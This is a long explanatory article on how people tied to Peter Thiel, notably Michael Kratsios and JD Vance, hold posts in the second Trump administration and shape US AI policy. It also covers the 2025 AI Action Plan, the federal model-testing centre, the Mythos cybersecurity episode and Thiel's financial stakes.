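# Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's network and US AI policy under the second Trump administration

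## Who belongs to Peter Thiel's network and what ties it to the administration

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was Facebook's first outside investor. People who once worked for him, took his money or built companies with him have held senior posts in the second Trump administration since it took office in January 2025. Three of them have helped make policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Michael Kratsios, formerly chief of staff at Thiel's own investment firm, heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). David Sacks, a colleague from PayPal, coordinated AI policy for the president until March 2026, a role informally called "AI czar". Vice President JD Vance worked at one of Thiel's funds and later took Thiel's backing for a fund of his own. The administration began with a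 programme of light regulation and fast AI development. Thiel had warned against regulating AI before any of the three took office, so it is easy to suspect that the programme is partly his.

What journalists call the Thiel network has no formal membership, so estimates of its size vary by source. A month after the 2024 election, Mathews (2024), in *How Peter Thiel’s network of right-wing techies is infiltrating*, traced the incoming officials to a few overlapping groups: early PayPal staff; the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper that Thiel founded in 1987; the venture capital firm Founders Fund; and Thiel's family office, foundation and other funds. In March 2025, Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel's network is quietly shaping Trump's government* put the number of people with ties to him at "more than a dozen". Two months later, Mathews (2025), in *Peter Thiel’s protégés*, added the Thiel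 Fellowship, which pays promising students to drop out and pursue a technical idea, and concluded that the network was staffing the administration even though Thiel, who has no formal role, was hardly visible in it.

Bloomberg defines a tie to Thiel loosely. It counts current and former employees, people who helped manage his fortune, and people who gained from his investments or charitable giving, so a former chief of staff counts the same as someone who once had a grant. Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, told Bloomberg that the current links between industry and government were "unprecedented in the modern era", and that the ambition went beyond profiting from state contracts to rebuilding how the government operates. He may be right about the ambition, but that doesn't establish which of the dozen people would listen to Thiel, or which of them have anything to do with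 AI.

### Thiel's firms

Thiel's firms are easy to mix up. In 2024 Mathews wrote that Kratsios had worked at Thiel Capital, and in 2025 that he had worked at Clarium Capital, a former Thiel hedge fund. He may well have worked at both firms, neither of which is Founders Fund.

| Organisation | What it is | Officials who came through it |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal | Payments company that Thiel co-founded and ran until its sale to eBay | Elon Musk, David Sacks, Ken Howery |
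| Thiel Capital | Thiel's own investment firm | Michael Kratsios |
| Mithril Capital | A separate Thiel investment fund | JD Vance |
| Founders Fund | Venture capital firm that Thiel co-founded | Ken Howery |
| Palantir | Software company with large government contracts; Thiel is co-founder and chairman | Gregory Barbaccia |
| Thiel's foundation | His personal charity | Jim O'Neill |

Thiel's financial interest differs among Palantir, Founders Fund and Thiel Capital. Palantir is publicly traded, and Thiel is its largest individual shareholder, with a stake that Sherwood News valued at nearly $10 billion. Palantir's government contracts therefore enrich him directly, regardless of what Founders Fund owns. Founders Fund had about $12 billion under management at the end of 2024, and its gains go to its partners and outside investors, whereas Thiel is the sole owner of Thiel Capital.

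### Who has held office, and who still does

Employment is the clearest tie, but it covers very different degrees of closeness. A chief of staff at Thiel Capital works for Thiel, while a government account manager at Palantir may never have met him, even though he is the company's chairman. Gregory Barbaccia joined Palantir as a government account manager in 2010, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Nextgov's *Gregory Barbaccia named federal CIO* (2025) noted that his last job before Washington was running information security at Theorem, an asset manager that uses machine learning.

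Barbaccia became federal chief information officer in January 2025, a post that sets policy for the government's own technology and helps draw up the IT budget that goes to Congress. He was also the government's chief AI officer, and in February 2026 he became acting head of the Technology Transformation Services, a unit of the General Services Administration (GSA), according to GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*. These jobs dealt directly with how agencies buy and use software, including AI, and only indirectly with the rules AI companies must follow. In July 2026 a White House official confirmed that he would leave at the end of August to return to Palantir, his former employer, according to FedScoop's *Outgoing federal CIO Greg Barbaccia will return to Palantir*. The head of the GSA had already revealed the move at a graduation ceremony.

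Another Palantir tie is closer to AI policy. Jacob Helberg, a former adviser to Palantir's chief executive, was confirmed in October 2025 as the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, a job that includes AI export controls. This account comes from *The 152 Appointees*, an unsigned website hostile to the network, which is useful for finding leads but should be used cautiously as evidence.

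Ken Howery's ties to Thiel are older and closer than Barbaccia's. He and Thiel worked together at PayPal and then launched Founders Fund. Trump made Howery ambassador to Sweden in his first term and ambassador to Denmark in his second. Howery was still in Copenhagen in September 2026, when Broberg interviewed him for the newspaper Jyllands-Posten (*»Så ønsker han Grønland, eller vil han være tilfreds med …?«*, 2026). In the interview, he agreed with Trump that security around Greenland must improve but avoided arguing that the United States should take the island over. ProPublica's *Trump Team Financials*, a database of officials' financial disclosures, lists his assets at $507 million or more, the tenth-largest fortune in the administration. So one of Thiel's closest associates in government has a job with no evident part in AI policy, which a list of names would not show.

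Jim O'Neill, a former chief executive of Thiel's foundation, was sworn in as deputy secretary of health and human services by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. on 9 June 2025, according to HHS's *Jim O’Neill Sworn in as Deputy Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2025). He later also served as acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The administration removed him as deputy secretary in February 2026 as part of a wider restructuring, according to University of Washington's *Jim O’Neill nominated as NSF director* (2026), and Trump then nominated him to lead the National Science Foundation. A Senate committee called off its vote on the nomination on 18 November 2026 after its Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, came out against him, according to Knott (2026), in *Senate Committee Cancels Vote on NSF Director*. Cassidy objected to O'Neill's conduct at the CDC and his part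 in the firing of its previous director, not to his connection to Thiel.

Thiel's main tie to Elon Musk is investment, though they also share a past at PayPal. Founders Fund was an early backer of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, his tunnelling firm the Boring Company and his brain-implant company Neuralink. These investments give Thiel a stake in Musk's success but little hold over Musk, who has since become the world's richest person. Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting operation, until the end of May 2025.

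Trae Stephens, a partner at Founders Fund, would have been the network's most direct link to the administration if he had become deputy defence secretary. He is also a co-founder and the executive chairman of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Trump and his inner circle met him in mid-November 2024 to discuss how to change the armed forces, according to people who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2024), and the Wall Street Journal reported that he was being considered for the deputy post. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that December that Trump had offered the job to Stephen Feinberg, the co-head of the private equity firm Cerberus, and Feinberg now holds it. Michael O'Hanlon, a military analyst at the Brookings Institution, thought the choice might reassure a military establishment worried about a deputy who leaned too far towards Silicon Valley.

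Fortune's *Peter Thiel*, an entry in the magazine's 2025 ranking of business leaders, named five key Thiel associates in government: Sacks, Musk, Barbaccia, Kratsios and Vance. By December 2026, only Kratsios and Vance still held the jobs that had put them on the list. Sacks had given up the czar's post but still chaired an outside advisory panel.

### The financial interest

Thiel and Founders Fund have a large financial stake in federal decisions about AI and defence. The fund has backed SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril, three of the start-ups that work most closely with the Pentagon, and Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models and employed Kratsios between his two spells in government. In June 2025 it put $1 billion into a $2.5 billion funding round for Anduril, its largest investment until then, according to the blog post *The Billionaire Moment* (2025). The round valued Anduril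 at $30.5 billion. Stephens was both a partner at Founders Fund and chairman of Anduril at the time.

Founders Fund also owns part of Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The Singaporean state investor GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the round, and Founders Fund was one of five co-leads. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor contributed. According to Fortune, the US government barred Anthropic four months later from giving foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the company disabled them. That the government restricted a company Founders Fund partly owns is some evidence against the theory that Thiel's network bends policy to suit its portfolio.

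Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI programme for handling battlefield data, has a ceiling of $1.3 billion and runs to 2029, according to *The 152 Appointees*. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may order, not the amount it has spent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) found that the company won $27 million in unclassified work in fiscal 2025 through a simplified route for buying commercial technology, 40% of everything the Pentagon spent that way. *The 152 Appointees* puts Palantir's spending on lobbying at about $1 million in 2016 and $6.08 million in 2025. These are the efforts of a company with its own management and many shareholders besides Thiel, and they would need explaining even if no former employee had gone to the White House.

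The 152 in that website's title is the number of appointees with some financial or professional link to Thiel. The site drew it from ProPublica's disclosure data when the database covered 1,472 people (it now covers 1,573). The count can mislead because 141 of the 152 qualified by holding Palantir stock, which the site concedes anyone can do. The other 11 are fewer than Bloomberg found by looking for people who had worked for Thiel's companies, helped to manage his fortune or gained from his investments and gifts.

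Many people with no other known connection to Thiel own Palantir stock. Stephen Miller, the architect of Trump's immigration policy and his chief of staff since November 2026, disclosed a holding of between $100,001 and $250,000, according to *Stephen Miller’s Financial Stake in ICE Contractor Palantir*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). Trump accumulated at least $260,000 of the stock in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and then praised the company on social media, including its ticker symbol. Filings also go out of date. Clark Minor, a former Palantir employee at the health department, sold between $1 million and $5 million of the shares in July 2025, as ProPublica's *Clark Minor* shows. For comparison, ProPublica found more than 200 appointees with money in cryptocurrency, and they are not generally considered one person's network.

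Shareholding raises a different problem, because an official who owns Palantir stock gains when Palantir wins a contract, no matter who chairs the company. POGO has pressed officials about this, and some have responded. Barbaccia, for example, sold a stake in Anduril. The remedy is the same for Miller as for a former Thiel employee, which is to sell the stock or stay out of the decision.

### Thiel's stated views

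Before the administration took office, Thiel had warned against government regulation, particularly of AI, as Mathews reported in December 2024. More broadly, he holds that technology and the economy have stagnated for decades and that politics should focus on getting them moving again. He told Fortune that he gave nothing to any campaign in 2024 partly because he doubted that the election would focus on "ending our decades-long technological and economic stagnation". His other reason was that he no longer thought money mattered much at the federal level.

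The two views are consistent, because someone who thinks the great danger is that too little gets invented will see serious harm in a rule that slows AI down. He made the statements before the administration had an AI policy, so he can't have tailored them to it. In them he favours light regulation and fast development, which is what the administration promised. But he doesn't say whether Washington should override state AI laws, which chips American firms may sell to China, or whether the government should test powerful models before their release, and officials have had to decide those questions.

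### What would count as influence

People who argue that Thiel shapes AI policy mostly point to the posts his associates hold. A post gives its holder access and some power, but it doesn't show whose wishes the holder carries out or whether the holder runs the policy. Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, was in charge of AI at the White House for eight months of 2026. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler". She is not part of the Thiel network, and Kratsios and Vance were in office throughout that period.

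Agreement between the policy and Thiel's opinions is weaker evidence of his influence than it looks, because so many others held the same opinions. Executives across the AI industry backed Trump's deregulation agenda, and a president who wanted light rules would naturally hire people who wanted them too. Kratsios had already served in Trump's first White House. Such officials could produce policy that matched Thiel's views without coordinating with him. But *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 some of the executives who had backed deregulation were calling Trump's improvised crackdown on AI companies worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed. Without knowing what Thiel said to whom, it is not safe to infer that he was steering policy when it matched his views, or that he had stopped when it later diverged from them.

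The remaining kind of evidence is documented intervention, meaning a record or firsthand account showing that Thiel asked for a particular thing before the decision and that his request made a difference. Such evidence exists for appointments. Steve Bannon, then Trump's chief strategist, told Vanity Fair (2017) on the record about the transition after the 2016 election, "I cannot overstate his impact on the transition." Bannon was well placed to know, but he misjudged what came next. He expected Thiel to take on responsibilities in intelligence, and Feinberg went on to lead the president's intelligence advisory board instead.

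Thiel introduced Vance to Trump at Mar-a-Lago in 2021. *Oligarchs and the Trump Admin* (2025), by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, reports that Thiel made calls in 2024 urging Trump to choose Vance as his running mate. If those calls influenced Trump, Thiel helped decide who became vice president and may have indirectly affected many policies through Vance. Crediting Thiel with a particular AI rule would require evidence that he, or someone acting for him, asked for that rule and that an official who could grant the request listened.

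## Michael Kratsios at the White House science office

Michael Kratsios worked for Thiel's firms for about six years before he entered government. He grew up in South Carolina, graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in political science and started out as an analyst at Barclays Capital. In 2010 he joined Clarium Capital and became its chief financial officer. He later moved to Thiel Capital, where he was a principal and Thiel's chief of staff.

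Thiel also gave Kratsios his start in politics by hiring him after the 2016 election to help with Trump's transition. In March 2017 Kratsios became deputy chief technology officer of the United States, at age 30. Almost everyone else had left the technology office by then. For a time he was also the only political appointee at OSTP, so he largely ran it, although an administration official told E&E News in February 2018 that he shared the work with two colleagues. The Senate confirmed him as chief technology officer by unanimous consent in August 2019. In July 2020 he also became the Pentagon's acting head of research and engineering.

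In 2021 Kratsios joined Scale AI as managing director and head of strategy. He came back in November 2024 to oversee technology policy for Trump's second transition, and helped lead the interviews for Musk's DOGE. Trump nominated him as OSTP director that December, and the Senate confirmed him by 74 votes to 25 on 25 March 2025. Thiel's patronage largely explains how Kratsios first got into the White House, but it explains his return less well, because by 2024 he had spent nearly four years in Trump's first administration and had already run OSTP.

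Some experts objected that he is not a scientist. He was the first nominee for the post without a doctorate, and he is also the president's science adviser, so his advice has to cover fields in which he has no training. The counterargument is that the job consists mostly of getting agencies to agree on a policy, which he had done before, and that the Senate committee that questioned him backed him 24 to 4. This is a fair defence of his work on AI policy but a weaker one for the rest of the job, because the vote shows that senators of both parties accepted him, not whether he can judge a dispute between physicists.

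### What an OSTP director can do

An OSTP director drafts policy, brings agencies together and advises the president. He cannot issue a rule that binds an AI company.

Trump's first moves on AI gave Kratsios the power to identify Biden-era measures for removal, but left the removal itself to the agencies responsible for them. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. Under Biden, leading developers had also agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with a new centre at the Commerce Department and to follow federal guidelines on testing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Three days after the revocation Trump signed a replacement order, printed in the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership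 in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might hinder American "dominance" in AI. The heads of the agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, as far as the law allowed.

Trump gave the same three advisers 180 days to write an action plan for AI. Kratsios has since had to defend the plan in Congress. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 and was the only witness at a House hearing in January 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The committee called the hearing to prepare legislation, which OSTP can suggest but not pass.

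### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the plan, formally titled *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Kratsios and Sacks signed the introduction with Marco Rubio, who was serving as both secretary of state and national security adviser.

The plan's signatories probably did not write most of it. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* credits Dean Ball, then a senior policy adviser at OSTP, as the "primary staff drafter". Ball did not claim that title when he introduced the plan in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post on his blog, Hyperdimensional. He named Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio as the authors, and thanked agencies across the government for comments that had "sharpened, refined, and strengthened" the text. More than 10,000 people and organisations had also answered a public request for ideas, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security. With so many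 contributors, it is hard to trace any one line to Kratsios, let alone to Thiel, for whom he used to work.

The plan contains more than 90 recommendations under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It recommends that agencies find and repeal federal rules that hold AI back, and review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission opened under Biden. It also recommends that agencies that fund AI consider whether a state's AI laws would make a grant less effective, and limit the funding if so. It says Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, but does not define prudent. Congress had just dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws after strong opposition, and CSET noted that the funding proposal closely resembled the moratorium.

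The most concrete proposals in America's AI Action Plan concern data centres. The plan would exempt data-centre work that normally does little environmental harm from full federal review, open federal land to data centres and the power plants that supply them, and stop existing power stations from closing early. For new supply, it prioritises geothermal energy, nuclear fission and fusion. CSET pointed out that it leaves out solar and wind.

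The plan calls for American companies to sell allies complete packages of chips, models, software and standards, so that those countries do not depend on China. The Commerce Department would also tighten controls on exports to adversaries, by exploring ways to check the location of advanced chips and by restricting components of chip-making machines as well as the machines. Allies that supplied adversaries with what the United States withheld could face tariffs.

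The plan also calls for federal agencies to buy large language models only from developers who keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It recommends that NIST, the government's standards institute, remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. CSET observed that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation.

For most of this OSTP depends on other people, as the division of the work makes clear.

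| Task | Who leads it |
|---|---|
| Asking businesses and the public which federal rules hinder AI | OSTP |
| Getting agencies to revise or repeal those rules | Office of Management and Budget |
| Writing a national plan for AI research | OSTP |
| Checking the location of advanced chips | Commerce, OSTP and the National Security Council |
| Arranging export packages for allies | Commerce |
| Testing frontier models for national security risks | The testing centre at Commerce |
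| Research on interpretability and control | The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA |

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government, not private companies. The plan's recommendations had no legal force until someone acted on them. Trump acted on some the day the plan came out, with executive orders on data-centre permits, exports and "woke AI" in federal procurement. The export order gave Kratsios a consulting role, along with Rubio, but put Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in charge of the new programme.

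#### Safety research and testing

Kratsios and his co-authors wrote more about safety than the plan's deregulatory reputation suggests. They concede that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. They therefore propose a DARPA programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a model within set limits) and robustness against inputs designed to make it fail. They justify the programme mainly on military grounds, arguing that an unpredictable system is hard to use where lives are at stake. They also call for realistic test sites, plans for responding when an AI system fails, and meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare evaluation methods.

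On biological weapons, they go beyond research and would require any institution with federal science funding to buy synthetic genetic material from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on institutions' assurances that they comply.

The plan would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work "in partnership with" American developers to test whether their frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. CAISI would also examine Chinese models for backdoors and Communist Party talking points. The plan does not propose requiring companies to hand over models before release, a question that came up again with Trump's order of June 2026. Ball described the plan's steps as ones that agencies could take with existing funding and legal powers,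 so it came with no new money.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised the provisions on interpretability and oversight as part of a growing agreement between the parties. It thought the rules on state funding and "objective" models would divide them again.

#### Who got what they asked for

Early reaction to the plan was mostly favourable, and CSET suggested this was because many of the most prominent respondents to the public consultation found their own ideas in it. R Street, a free-market think tank, welcomed the plan in *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* as a programme built on the freedom to innovate and invest. In *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*, Edwards (2025) reported for Ars Technica that critics called the plan a big favour to Big Tech.

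The consultation left a public record of companies' views. Several large companies used it to complain about a "patchwork" of AI regulation, and the plan's recommendation on state funding closely matches what they wanted. This doesn't prove that their letters caused the recommendation, but it is more direct evidence of influence than Kratsios's old job, and it points to the industry as a whole. Large companies didn't always get their way. Google and many others stressed that America needs immigrants to keep its lead in AI talent, but the plan doesn't mention immigration, which divides Trump's supporters.

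### Kratsios's first-term policy

Kratsios favoured light regulation long before 2025. In May 2018 he told a group of companies that the first Trump administration would not regulate AI heavily, and in February 2020 he criticised the European Union's plan to do so. He led the American AI Initiative, which Trump began with an executive order in February 2019. A second order, in December 2020, promoted trustworthy AI in federal agencies. The administration still lists both orders on its website, in *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*.

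In 2025 Kratsios was repeating a position he had held in public for seven years, which makes it less likely that he needed any instruction from Thiel. It is unclear whether he formed that position while working for Thiel or whether Thiel liked him partly because he already held it.

The later programme is much larger, though. In the first Trump term, light regulation mostly meant discouraging new federal rules. In 2025 it also meant using federal money to discourage state rules, and it came with a building programme for data centres and power. Other parts of the plan would add rules. Some laboratories would have to screen their DNA suppliers, chip-equipment makers would face new export controls, and developers selling models to the federal government would have to satisfy it that those models are objective.

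### Science, diplomacy and the advisory council

Much of Kratsios's other work follows from the plan. America's AI Action Plan called for automated laboratories and better scientific datasets, and on 24 November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The plan also criticised international bodies for pushing "burdensome regulations". Kratsios took the same position at the UN Security Council in September 2025, when he rejected calls for international regulation of AI, and he returned for another meeting on AI a year later. In April 2026 the White House published a memorandum in which he accused China of "exploiting American expertise and innovation" by copying American AI models. On these issues he sides firmly with American companies against foreign regulators and rivals, as the president does.

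Kratsios comes closest to Thiel's views in science policy. In July 2026 he published recommendations for renewing federal research, as Edwards (2026) reported in *White House OSTP Report Offers Recommendations to Revitalize R&D Enterprise*. That October he told the economist Tyler Cowen, in a New York Times interview, that science is slowing down and that private companies should take a bigger part in it. Thiel has complained of technological stagnation for years, but so have many others, and Donovan (2026), in *What’s Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*, called the evidence for a slowdown relatively weak. The resemblance concerns how to fund research and has little to do with how to govern AI.

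Kratsios also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) with Sacks. Trump set up the panel by executive order in January 2025 but did not name its first 13 members until 25 March 2026 (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*, 2026). They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were not among them (Fortune, 2026).

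John Martinis, a physicist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, is the only current academic on the new council. Mervis (2026) reports in *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* that Biden's council had 30 members, two-thirds of whom belonged to the National Academies, the country's leading scientific bodies. In its policy newsletter, the American Institute of Physics called the new line-up a striking departure from the councils of four earlier presidents, but noted that Trump could still expand it to as many as 24 members.

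By November 2026, Trump had commissioned a report from PCAST on the risks of AI. The executives on the council know things about building AI that professors don't, but PCAST now has to judge their companies' products, and several of its members run companies that would have to pay to address those risks.

### Model testing

Kratsios may have gone beyond advising in one area, the testing of frontier models. In spring 2026 Lutnick invited him and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report by The Information. By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.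 A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. The Information relied on unnamed officials for all of this, and Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre was in poor shape. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

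Two former officials told the Associated Press (AP) that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP did not name the office, so it is unclear from its account whether the staff now report to Kratsios.

Critics quoted in the ABC News version of the story fear that the White House could politicise the tests, and that staff might soften or withhold their findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president would give the centre more standing and perhaps a bigger budget. Both could be right. The centre has $10 million and no permanent head, so it needs a powerful backer. OpenAI, whose models it would test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. But outsiders cannot easily judge the centre's independence while it publishes nothing. The new reporting line probably did not cause this gap in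 publication, which had begun by August, before the reported plan to move the three officials.

Founders Fund's stake in Anthropic gives Thiel an interest in these tests, and Kratsios, his former chief of staff, has a say over them, so it is fair to question Kratsios's role. But neither Reuters nor the Associated Press reported any attempt by Thiel to influence the results.

Kratsios may also have less say than the October plan implied. Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar that month. In late November, Clayton was also due to take over Cairncross's cyber office until the Senate decides whether to confirm Kirsten Davies to run it, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the job of overseeing CAISSI goes with the office, Kratsios now shares that job with the man who coordinates AI policy across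 the government.

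## JD Vance: his ties to Thiel and his positions on AI

Vance probably owes Thiel more than any other official in the administration does. Both he and Kratsios got jobs and a start in politics through Thiel, but Vance also got money for his investment firm and his Senate campaign.

| Year | What Thiel did |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Spoke at Yale Law School, where Vance was a student |
| 2016 | Took Vance on at Mithril Capital |
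| 2019–2020 | Invested in Narya Capital, Vance's new venture firm in Ohio, which raised $93 million |
| 2021 | Introduced Vance to Trump, and gave $10 million to Protect Ohio Values, a political committee supporting Vance's run for the Senate |
| 2022 | Raised his total for that committee to about $15 million |

*Peter Thiel Will Buy JD Vance the Presidency* (Coleman, 2026), a newsletter post openly hostile to both men, covers most of this story, but Vance has given his own account of how it began. In a 2020 essay on his conversion to Catholicism, he called Thiel's Yale talk the most significant moment of his time at the law school. Thiel had argued that ambitious graduates were wasting themselves competing for prestigious jobs while technology stagnated. Vance also wrote that Thiel, a Christian and possibly the smartest person he had ever met, upset his assumption that clever people were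 atheists. Thiel thus had a part in the faith that people often cite as evidence of Vance's independence from him.

The $15 million was among the largest sums anyone had spent on a single Senate candidate, and Coleman adds that Thiel brought in other rich donors. Thiel's money kept Vance in the race, but he was behind in most polls until Trump endorsed him in April 2022, a few weeks before he won the primary. Thiel spent a similar amount that year on Blake Masters, a former Thiel Capital executive running in Arizona. Masters also won Trump's endorsement and the nomination but lost the election. Narya had other wealthy backers, including Marc Andreessen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

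Less is known about the two men's relationship since Vance took office. Coleman reports that they have shared a meal at the vice president's residence. In September 2026 Thiel was interviewed on MD Meets, the podcast of Mathias Döpfner, who heads the German media company Axel Springer. Döpfner asked whether Thiel preferred Vance or Marco Rubio as the next Republican presidential candidate. According to RT en Español's *Fundador de Palantir tiene claro a qué figura apoyaría en las presidenciales* (2026), Thiel replied that he still supported Vance but feared that either man would find it very hard to win. RT is a Russian state outlet and published the answer in Spanish translation, but it links to the original video.

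Thiel was expressing a preference about elections in that exchange, not promising money or discussing AI policy. He was also speaking in friendly company. *Politico's $50M Peter Thiel Problem* (Duran, 2025), citing German press accounts, reports that Döpfner's son was once chief of staff at Thiel Capital and later started a venture fund with $50 million from Thiel.

### The Paris speech

Vance set out his views on AI in his first major policy speech as vice president, at an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", the administration would resist excessive regulation, AI would stay free of ideological bias, and American workers would benefit from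 it.

Vance is closest to Thiel in his argument against regulation. He said that heavy rules could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", and that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that the EU's Digital Services Act made American companies police so-called misinformation, and that its data-protection law, GDPR, cost small firms so much that some had blocked European users. Near the end, he acknowledged that not all safety concerns should "go out the window".

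After the speech, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. More than 60 countries, including China, did sign, the Associated Press reported (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). An unnamed White House official told NPR that signing would be "inappropriate" before Trump had his own AI plan (Tri States Public Radio, 2025). So the refusal was the administration's position, whatever Vance thought of it. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that the United States should not stand alone on AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, insisted that AI must be safe but conceded some ground to Vance by saying that Europe also had to cut red tape.

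One passage in the speech sounds much like Thiel. Vance said that for 20 years people had pictured innovation as engineering in "the world of bits", whereas AI would depend on and transform "the world of atoms". Thiel has long used the same contrast to argue that computing advanced while the physical economy stagnated. Thiel told Döpfner that he had changed his mind about stagnation "to some extent", according to an AI-assisted summary on the website CEO Interviews. Vance very likely picked up the idea from Thiel. He concluded from it that the West needed power stations and chip factories, which almost everyone in the AI industry also wanted by 2025.

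Vance complained about ideological bias in image generators that had portrayed George Washington as black. Thiel has held similar views since at least 1995, when he and David Sacks published *The Diversity Myth*, a book attacking multiculturalism at Stanford. But opposition to "woke" technology is so common among Republicans that their agreement is little evidence of Thiel's influence on Vance.

#### Workers

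Vance said at the summit that AI "will never replace human beings" and that most of its immediate uses would supplement people's work. The following month he said at an event hosted by Andreessen's venture firm that "we shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence" (Nextgov, *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers*, 2025). Vance's forecast is close to Thiel's argument in his 2014 book *Zero to One* that computers complement people and seldom substitute for them.

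Vance and Thiel differ on what the government owes workers. In Paris, Vance guaranteed workers "a seat at the table" in all major federal policy decisions, and said government, business and labour organisations had a duty to work together. By July 2026 he was warning that it would lead to communism if the wealth from AI went to a small part of society, according to a summary in Newsquawk's *US VP Vance says we are trying to lower interest rates*. Thiel's remedy for discontent is faster growth. Vance wants growth too, but he also talks about who should get the proceeds and about giving labour some bargaining power.

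#### Large technology companies

Thiel and Vance disagree more sharply about large companies. *Zero to One* advises founders to build monopolies and defends creative monopolies as good for society. According to Newsquawk's summary, Vance said in 2026 that the biggest risk from AI was a "hyper-monopolist" that dominated the field and influenced the government, and that failing to use antitrust law against Big Tech in the 2000s had been a big mistake.

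He already held this view as a senator in 2024, when he called for breaking up Google and praised Lina Khan, Joe Biden's chief antitrust enforcer, whom much of Silicon Valley detested.

Vance's suspicion of large companies also gives him a reason to oppose regulation. He told the Paris summit that the loudest calls for rules often came from market leaders, and that politicians should ask whether a safety rule would serve the public or the incumbent. Thiel reaches the same conclusion because he thinks regulation prolongs stagnation. They would probably disagree about a law that restrained only the largest AI companies, since it wouldn't protect incumbents but would still, in Thiel's view, prolong stagnation.

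In the speech, Vance condemned authoritarian regimes for using AI to spy on people and capture foreign data, and promised to block them. He did not discuss surveillance by the American government, which buys Palantir's data-linking software.

### Mythos and the spring of 2026

In Paris, Vance had treated AI safety mainly as a distraction. Fourteen months later he was discussing it by phone with the heads of the AI companies because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned executives a week before the release about the security of their models and how to respond to cyberattacks. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* describes a call in April that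 included Elon Musk and took place after Mythos's capabilities had become clear. There were probably two calls, unless one of the accounts has the timing wrong.

*How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, gives the fullest account of the April call. Vance, alarmed by a White House briefing, told the executives that models like Mythos could be used against small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments were not equipped to cope. He told them, "We all need to work together on this."

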